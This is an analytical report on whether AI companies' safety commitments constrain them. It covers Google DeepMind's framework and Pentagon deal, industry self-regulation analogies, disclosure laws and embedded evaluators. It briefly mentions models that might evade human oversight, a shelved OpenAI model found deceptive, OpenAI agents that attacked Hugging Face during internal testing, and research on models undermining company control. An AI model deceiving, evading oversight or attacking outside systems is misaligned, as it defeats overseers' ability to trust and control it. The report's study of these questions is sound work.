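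Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule the body's advice, but a yearly report to the company's AI employees would have disclosed any such decision. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they had not done so when Google signed. He also says senior managers had assured him Google would never accept such terms. This is one participant's account, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

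More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Turner and Kirsch left over it, and so did René Mayrhofer, a Google director who complained that none of it was "being debated or communicated within the company" (Business Today, 2026). Google seems to have ignored these critics instead of punishing them. In April 2024, by contrast, it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against its contract with Israel.

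Google's internal reviews sometimes stop a project. Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew from bidding on a drone contract after an ethics review. The review could work because the contract's purpose was obvious from the start. When Google signs a contract that allows any lawful purpose, it approves uses before anyone knows what they are.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google published its own frontier safety framework in May 2024 and calls it simply the Frontier Safety Framework. It is built around *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could do severe harm if nobody added protections. The third version, from September 2025, covers these areas:

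| Area | A model reaches the level when |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | It gives people with modest resources enough help to cause severe harm |
| Cyberattacks | It gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm |
| Manipulation | It can systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with severe results |
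| AI research | It has greatly sped up AI progress, or could replace any Google team that improves AI at similar cost |
| Loss of control | It reasons well enough about its own situation that it might get around human oversight |

Google tests its models against *alert thresholds*, which it sets below the critical levels so that it has warning before a model reaches them. When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a response plan. If the model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case, an argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable. A governance body must accept that argument before Google makes the model generally available. In 2025 Google extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could transform AI research.

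The body that decides is harder to identify. In the February 2025 version, Google named three councils that might approve a response plan: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council. It did not explain what happens if they disagree. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, led the first council. Ibrahim and Helen King, a vice president, chaired the second, which Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes as an "internal review group". This arrangement has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation committee, weak as those may be.

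The framework's stop condition has never been firm. The 2024 version covered the case where a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready. Google said it would then put deployment or development on hold, or add other measures such as more precise tests, which a company will usually prefer to a pause.

Google also wrote in February 2025 that its protections would make society safer only if all the relevant companies did as much, and that whether it followed the framework might depend on whether they adopted something similar. The first point is largely right, since a thief can steal a dangerous model from whichever company has the weakest security. But the second is a very broad escape clause. Anthropic's 2024 exception at least applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. Google did not specify which rival,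 which safeguard or how large a gap would release it from the framework.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Within days anyone with a free account could use it. Tulsee Doshi, who led Gemini's product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

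Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. Critics said it had too little detail to assess the model and noted that it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published more detail on 28 April. In later documentation, it reported that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The framework is meant to detect this kind of result, and the public learned of it after the model was already in wide use.

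In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and 15 other companies had agreed there to be open about how they carried out their safety frameworks and to explain outsiders' role in assessing risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model it released in March. It also said the institute had received the model only after the release.

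Google's defense is consistent with the wording of the Seoul text, which set no deadline for publishing anything, but it is weak on substance. Calling a release "experimental" does not reduce the risk to a public that can already use the model, and a company that applies the label at its own discretion can postpone disclosures whenever it likes. There is no sign that Google skipped its tests, but for several weeks outsiders had to take that on trust and go without results they could have used.

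### Hassabis on why to build and when to slow down

Hassabis justifies building AGI mainly by its benefits. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he predicted that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, and listed new drugs, clean energy and eventually an end to scarcity among the benefits. He thought AGI was probably only a few years away. He was confident that people could solve the technical risks, but only with enough "time and space", which he wrote the field was not taking.

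That leaves open why his own company doesn't take it. He blames an "extremely intense" commercial and geopolitical race, and he has described his own part in it similarly. After ChatGPT's success, he told his biographer Sebastian Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on Google's lawn, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

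He proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the government. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. The body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough and a slowdown was "deemed necessary", but he named no test result that would make it necessary. Nate Soares objected that there was no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous, and the writer Eli Tyre asked whether a company could escape the tests by using a model only internally.

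The proposal would still be an improvement, since a test that a company must pass to sell is harder to waive than a framework it wrote itself. But Hassabis promises nothing on Google's behalf. Much like the AI employees who signed that month's joint statement, he asks for someone else to order a slowdown, and he does not say what Google would do without such an order.

### A promise the parent can overrule

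On 5 August 2026, three weeks after the essay, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports directly to Pichai, but without the title of chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes memos by Pichai and Kavukcuoglu. Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu wrote that DeepMind must operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

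*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to DeepMind engineers, the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Even if that is accurate, the move exposes a weakness in Hassabis's bet on trust. Anyone who relied on DeepMind's caution because he ran it now has to decide whether to trust Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, and the published rules don't oblige either of them to keep his promises.

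A subsidiary like DeepMind can sincerely promise how it will behave, but not what its owner will do with the results. Ibrahim could therefore speak for DeepMind's designs but not for Google Cloud's contracts. OpenAI's structure at least puts a nonprofit legally above the business, whereas at Google the business owns the lab that has the mission.

The staff's remaining option is to leave, and some have. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, left to start a company on the day of the reorganization. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason. In May 2026, a group of DeepMind's London employees launched a bid to unionize, but Google has declined to recognize the union voluntarily. Departures hurt Google, but they also remove the people most likely to object next time.

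Ownership by a rich company could have made a long safety delay easier for DeepMind than for OpenAI or Anthropic. Google earns most of its money elsewhere, and Micah Hill-Smith of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that it could do very well in AI without having the best model, while for OpenAI and Anthropic winning is "pretty existential". Google did fall months behind in 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, but engineers blamed neglected coding skills, not caution, and Pichai responded by speeding up.

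## What separates credible restraint from rationalization

Anthropic's pledge to pause, Google's ban on weapons work and OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival all sounded firm when the companies made them, but each became weaker or vaguer as the time to keep it approached. Seven questions help outsiders anticipate such changes. Most of them are about rules, people and dates, which are easier to establish than executives' motives.

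1. Did the organization name a stop condition in advance? If it didn't, it can look at the results first and then decide that they are acceptable.
2. Who judges whether the condition has been met? Anyone can read a date, but "adequate safeguards" leaves a lot to the judge.
3. Can people who profit from going ahead overrule or remove the judge? Profit here includes grants, budgets and prestige.
4. What did restraint cost? If a promise has never cost anything, nobody has really tested it.
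5. Who can change the rule, and did they change it as it began to bind?
6. Can staff object without losing their jobs or money?
7. Does the rationale lapse when its premise fails? If the organization carries on and finds a new reason, the old one was probably not guiding it.

The table gives the answers for each case, with "not known" where no public source settles the matter.

| Case | Stop condition in advance | Who judges | Can those who profit overrule or remove the judge? | Cost of restraint | Rule changed as it began to bind | Protection for dissenters | Rationale lapses with its premise |
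|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No | Government and army leaders | No separate judge | No restraint | No rule | No, Rotblat had to hide his reason for leaving | No |
| Secret US biodefense projects | Only the treaty's limits | Government lawyers | Lawyers served the same government | Not known | No, but the US rejected inspections in 2001 | Not known | Not known |
| Homeland Security biodefense center | No | Senior department officials | The Secretary settles deadlocks | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
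| Flu researchers' halt, 2012–13 | No | The researchers | Same people | A year's work | They ended it when they chose | Not known | Not known |
| NIH review from 2017 | Partly, eight criteria | NIH, advised by its parent department | Yes, NIH decided | One of four projects unfunded | Broader rules replaced it in 2026 | Not known | Nobody checked the promised benefits |
| US review of software flaws | Partly, criteria without weights | Ten agencies | Agencies can appeal as far as the president | Secret | Not known | Not known | Sometimes, ten decisions reversed in 2023 |
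| FireEye | No | Managers | Same people | Hard to separate from the cost of the theft | No rule | Not known | Not known |
| Trenchant | No, only a limit on buyers | The manager who broke it | Same person | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| NSO Group | Partly, misuse by a customer | Internal committee | Not known | Over $100 million, by its own count | It stopped publishing key figures in 2026 | Not known | Sometimes, ten customers cut off |
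| Google's Project Zero | Yes, a 90-day deadline | Anyone with a calendar | Google could, but visibly | Publicity for Google's own flaws | Extra days for everyone after a 2015 dispute | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI | Yes, loosely worded | Altman or his stand-in | A foundation committee can halt releases, but staff and investors undid the 2023 firing | Two weeks of some training and a shelved model | It wrote the standard when it needed it | Disputed | No, it kept building after taking investors |
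| Anthropic's safety policy | Yes in 2023, weaker now | Chief executive and policy officer | Founders hold most votes, but the trust must approve some reports | Six weeks' delay to pretraining | Yes, in February 2026 | Yes, on paper | Promised, without a named test |
| Claude Mythos | No published standard | Not known | Not known | Nine weeks of general sales | No fixed rule | Not known | Not known |
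| Cryptography findings | No | The companies and the NSA | Not known | Reportedly almost two months of research | No fixed rule | Not known | Not known |
| Google DeepMind | Partly, a hold or other measures | Internal councils | Yes, Google | A bid for a Pentagon contract | Yes, in 2025 | Mostly ignored, some fired in 2024 | Not known |

Eleven of the fifteen rows have no answer about dissenters. This shouldn't count against those organizations, because one that treats its critics well may never have had to prove it. Adding up the good answers would also be a mistake, because a strong answer to one question can make another unimportant. For example, people can see whether Project Zero kept to a deadline without knowing how it treats its critics. FireEye had no rule and still behaved well after its tools were stolen.

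### The questions that divide the cases best

Naming a stop condition in advance matters, but it is a poor test of credible restraint because a vague condition like OpenAI's passes as easily as a precise one. Sacrifice is also a limited test, since most of the companies can point to something they gave up.

A more useful question is who decides whether to stop. In nearly every case, the people who decided either wanted to go ahead or worked for someone who did. Few dangers can be handled with a fixed date like Project Zero's disclosure deadline, so most organizations need a person to decide.

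The US Navy's experience suggests that an insider can judge whether safeguards are good enough. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat, the last being the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy then set up a safety system called SUBSAFE, which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in 2011. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. When the commission published its report, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under the system. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive is responsible for the schedule and also has a large say in whether the safeguards are good enough.

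The timing of rule changes is the most revealing evidence, because outsiders can establish it without knowing anyone's intentions. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that automates research. The lower one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and reaching it would have required Anthropic to write a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks after admitting that such capabilities were getting harder to rule out, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold and, as GovAI explains, kept only the higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Google deleted its list of banned weapons work a year before it signed its Pentagon deal. Project Zero also loosened its rule after a dispute, but it gave every software maker the same extra days and announced the change.

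The test closest to the definition of a rationalization is whether work continues after its stated reason no longer holds, but such reasons rarely fail in public. The clearest example is still the atomic bomb, which most of its builders kept working on after the German threat had gone. OpenAI likewise kept building after it gave up the purely nonprofit status it had offered as a reason to trust it. The government's yearly review of software flaws did better on this test because it sometimes reversed earlier decisions.

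### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The chemical industry offers unusually good data on whether self-imposed rules change what companies do. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed all American chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

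Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own pollution targets and graded its own progress. No outsider had to check the grades, and in its first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. It covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. At any time, between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

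American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of that size and industry, and measured how the gap changed from year to year.

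Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that allows for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period, so members could honestly have pointed to large reductions and credited the program, and only the comparison with nonmembers shows that they would have been mistaken.

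Large, well-known companies were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. The heavier polluters may have wanted help, or protection from criticism. King and Lenox warned that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike and gives members something to show in court after an accident. The same worry applies to frontier safety frameworks. By March 2026, according to GovAI, 11 other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting one, so it is no longer possible to tell much about a company just from the fact that it has a framework.

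The program seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method put the figure at about two-thirds of an accident. The program probably did better against accidents than pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while other people breathe most of its emissions. If so, voluntary codes work best when they help companies serve their own interests. An AI company's framework would then be better at preventing failures that annoy customers than at reducing risks that fall mainly on everyone else.

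The National Commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably, citing an analysis that credited executives of leading firms with putting pressure on laggards. Any such pressure in the early years did not make members cut emissions faster than other companies. The program introduced outside certification in 2005. A draft paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification lowered members' emissions relative to other plants but did not change how quickly those emissions were falling. Certification may have helped a little, but the question is unsettled.

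### Rules that drift away from the work

A company can sign a code sincerely and still carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan explained how in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organization needs the confidence of investors, legislators and the public, and earns it partly by having the committees, officers and policies people expect of a responsible organization. But applying those policies strictly would interrupt the work or document its failures, so the organization lets its daily work diverge from its formal rules, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*.

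Decoupling has recognizable signs. Managers leave important decisions to professionals whom they don't supervise closely. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". A hospital can always meet the goal of treating patients. Inspections become ceremonial, and outsiders accept them because accepting a credential is easier than examining the work behind it.

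Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organizations often act in good faith, and took no position on whether decoupling makes organizations worse for society overall. Their theory helps explain how an AI company can employ hundreds of worried, hardworking safety researchers who have little effect on when it trains its next model.

It also suggests judging a review by what it has changed rather than by how many tests the reviewers ran. By that measure, OpenAI's safety committee, which has twice asked for a delay, has a better record than DeepMind's ethics board, which reportedly met once. A review that sometimes inconveniences executives probably affects the work.

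### What gave INPO's reviews force

Self-regulation has a much better reputation in the American nuclear industry, although the formal arrangement looks weak. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Most of its directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects, and it keeps its reports confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that it was unusual for an industry to oversee a body while giving it "ample authority" to press individual members to change.

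According to the National Commission, in about 2010 INPO sent roughly 20 people to inspect each nuclear site for two weeks every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry but could not work for the company being inspected. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's insurer could also see the grades and charged less for well-run sites. INPO reported any serious problems it found to the federal regulator, which could close the plant.

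INPO used this influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including workers asleep on the job, and were not satisfied with the owner's response. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, a panel INPO convened condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

The most important test is whether the organization under review can overrule its judge. The utilities that profited from nuclear power could together have weakened INPO, but none could do so alone. Each also had a reason to want the others inspected strictly, because an accident anywhere would hurt them all. OpenAI and Anthropic can mostly overrule their judges, so their arrangements are weaker than an industry body run by their rivals would be.

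Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reported that a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none by about 2011, while radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Wallace was a former utility executive who admired INPO. His figures are weaker evidence than King and Lenox's because every utility belonged to INPO, which left no nonmembers for comparison. Federal inspectors also worked in the plants and may account for some of the improvement.

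INPO also benefited from not being a lobby group. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation, and an industry representative told the National Commission that those standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed for AI could turn out like either institution, and keeping it out of lobbying would be an easy precaution.

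AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. King and Lenox noted that regulation had reduced competition between utilities, which made it easier for them to lend staff and share lessons. An AI company that did the same would be letting rivals see its most valuable secrets. Safety also paid in the nuclear industry, whereas delaying an AI model usually just loses money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from 1998 that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

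Even INPO's position is less secure than it was. Camacho reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join, and that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program belonged to INPO's supplier program. Oklo, a startup Sam Altman has supported, hopes to join. The federal regulator plans to inspect plants less often because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. But that culture developed under a regulator that could close a plant, and it may weaken with fewer inspections.

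King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can punish cheating. King later added, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that it also requires a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change. A program that can't correct its mistakes will eventually lose its members' respect.

### Hard cases

This need for correction makes it hard to judge an organization that rewrites its own rule. Anthropic's old policy was flawed because announcing that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to find the danger. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the 2026 policy but came to see it more positively. It doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an open change to a pledge the company would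 not keep. It also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company went ahead.

An honest repair fixes the stated flaw and leaves the rule about as demanding as before. If the flaw was an incentive to overlook danger, Anthropic could have handed the tests to outsiders and kept the pledge to pause. It would also help to know whether anyone at the company wrote down the flaw before the rule became inconvenient, and whether any revisions made the rule stricter.

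The history of Anthropic's exception for rivals is less encouraging. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this into the broader exception for less careful rivals, and in 2026 it dropped the pledge itself. Each change is defensible, but all of them weakened the commitment. Anthropic has since clarified, in version 3.1 of the policy, that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but so can any company. The 2026 revision seems to improve Anthropic's reporting while weakening its promises about what it will do.

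Restraint can also be good advertising. Meyer and Rowan describe a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner. It gets less teaching for its money, but the famous name can attract grants and better students. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos probably worked similarly. A mixed motive is no reason to dismiss restraint. It may make restraint last longer, as cheaper insurance did at nuclear plants.

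To learn what a company would do without praise, outsiders need examples of costly restraint that it never publicized, or that continued after journalists lost interest. Restraint is also more credible when it makes the company look bad. A newspaper revealed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, and the news exposed the model's deceptiveness, so OpenAI probably wasn't seeking publicity. Anthropic's chief executive announced its November delay in an essay, so that delay is weaker evidence of what the company would do without praise. But Anthropic delayed training its next model, which matters more to its business than holding back a finished one for a few weeks.

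The hardest objection is that a strict rule may hand the lead to a worse rival. This is sometimes true, and a company that obeyed its rule anyway could make the world more dangerous. But a company that believes this argument should act on all of its implications. It would name the rival and explain what the rival does worse. It would go only as fast as it needed to stay ahead and slow down if the rival fell back, whereas a company that is rationalizing will keep the same pace and soon cite a different rival. A company that believes the argument would also want strict rules for everyone. In March 2026, GovAI thought that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument implied, though Amodei asked for much more in November.

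The argument also applies only to rules that would slow a company down. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. A careless rival would gain little from either promise, so a company that refused to make them would need a different justification.

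## What outsiders can check

Safety-branded organizations make some claims that outsiders can check and others that they can't, often in the same document. GovAI suggested that Anthropic promise a minimum level of spending on safety, which an auditor could confirm from the company's accounts. But no audit could establish that a rival would have behaved worse in Anthropic's place.

| What a check requires | Examples of claims |
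|---|---|
| Public records | When a company changed its safety policy, whether it published a promised report, what it told investors |
| Inside access | Whether staff ran the tests properly, when training started, what the redacted pages contain |
| Something nobody has yet | Why leaders made a choice, what a rival would have done, whether a model that can recognize a test behaves the same way outside it |

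Organizations can sometimes make their claims easier to check. In April, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its reports on unfixed software flaws so that outsiders could later confirm what it had known. Companies rarely do this unless a law or a skeptical customer gives them a reason.

### What the law makes companies disclose

US securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts every year and further accounts every quarter, and to disclose certain major events promptly. If a prospectus contains a false statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Deliberate fraud can lead to prison. Lawyers therefore check these documents closely, but they do so to protect the company from lawsuits by investors. A misleading sentence about pandemic risk may give nobody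 grounds to sue if it didn't affect the share price. Courts also seldom punish vague optimism, so it is safer for a company to say it takes safety seriously than to promise something by a certain date.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. This makes it harder for a company to put off defining its next danger threshold until it needs one.

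| Rules | What companies must reveal | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Facts that would matter to investors | Everyone | Damages, and prison for deliberate fraud |
| SB 53 | Framework, changes to it, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents | Everyone, except that incident reports go to the state | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Everyone, except that incident reports go to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
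| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework and a report on each of the most capable models | Mainly the EU's AI Office, with some public summaries | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three AI laws allow penalties for false or misleading information, though SB 53 exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, based on the figure in Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Being found to have lied would probably harm a safety-branded company more than the fine would.

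A bigger weakness is that each company writes the framework it has to obey. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and leaves the legal requirements to separate compliance documents, much as OpenAI did with its second framework. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. If outsiders catch Anthropic violating the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the violation is therefore not necessarily illegal, although a false public statement about following the policy might be.

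SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but they send summaries of their assessments to a state office, not to the public. Like the treaty declarations on biodefense, these summaries depend on the honesty of whoever writes them.

### Change logs and risk reports

Policy change logs are among the easiest records to use. Anthropic keeps its current policy online and lists what changed in each version, so anyone can verify that most revisions made the policy easier to follow. But it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, in which case critics can't learn of a weaker rule until it applies. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and promises to report whether it met them. It describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments", but outsiders can compare the old and new roadmaps to see which goals were removed.

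Anthropic's risk reports contain more about its models but are harder to check, because the company can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. It must acknowledge each redaction and try to explain it. At least 200 employees get the full version, which makes an outright lie risky, though carefully worded misleading statements are less likely to be exposed.

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The number mattered because a doubling is one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested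 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report made the company seem more confident, and further from its early warning threshold, than it was, though it did not exactly say anything false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. No outsider could have worked this out from the public version.

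### Scoring companies against their promises

Several groups have tried to score AI companies using public records. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and 16 companies had signed by the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, uses a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

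A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security that it keeps quiet about gets the same score as one that leaves its models unprotected, and companies can have decent reasons to keep quiet about security. The study is good evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies kept this promise, but much weaker evidence that the companies broke it.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators, partly from a questionnaire, and eight outside experts used that evidence to grade eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people. The institute campaigns on AI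 risk, and a different panel might have given higher grades, though probably not good ones for existential safety. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than three months after this edition.

Simpler checklists have a different problem, because they can count weak and strong commitments equally. When METR compared 12 companies' safety policies that month, it found conditions for halting development in eight of them, but it counted Google's loose condition the same as Anthropic's much firmer one.

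All these projects mostly measure what companies have written. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's code against mandatory pollution reports, but AI has no comparable figures. Incident reports under SB 53 might have supplied some, but California will publish them only as anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Those totals could show whether the industry is having more accidents, but not which companies are having them.

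### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got access to a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs. Outsiders can examine those procedures only as *embedded evaluators*, who work within the company with access close to an employee's.

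In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

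| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests and records, and more if OpenAI agrees |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks, from early December |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
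| Publication | Anthropic cannot block a report | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Transluce can say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better on paper, at least for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge.

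OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because the company's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Transluce will give its full findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. This is somewhat useful because the committee otherwise depends heavily on managers for information.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. With even a short delay, the findings could appear after customers have moved on to the next model. Anthropic has given up its veto, but slow negotiations over redactions could have a similar effect.

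Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said the limits on its access might prevent it from reaching a definite answer. Apollo could say so publicly because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work. Every evaluator should have at least that right, because otherwise readers may assume that an evaluator who reports no problem was able to look for one.

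For a report on Anthropic, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined the company's internal data on computing power, staffing and test results between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

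METR then had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove "any non-public information" from this report, which is far broader than the narrow categories of removable information it announced in October. METR had started the work before that announcement, which may explain the difference. If Anthropic has the same broad right over METR's later reports, the limits it announced in October will have had little effect.

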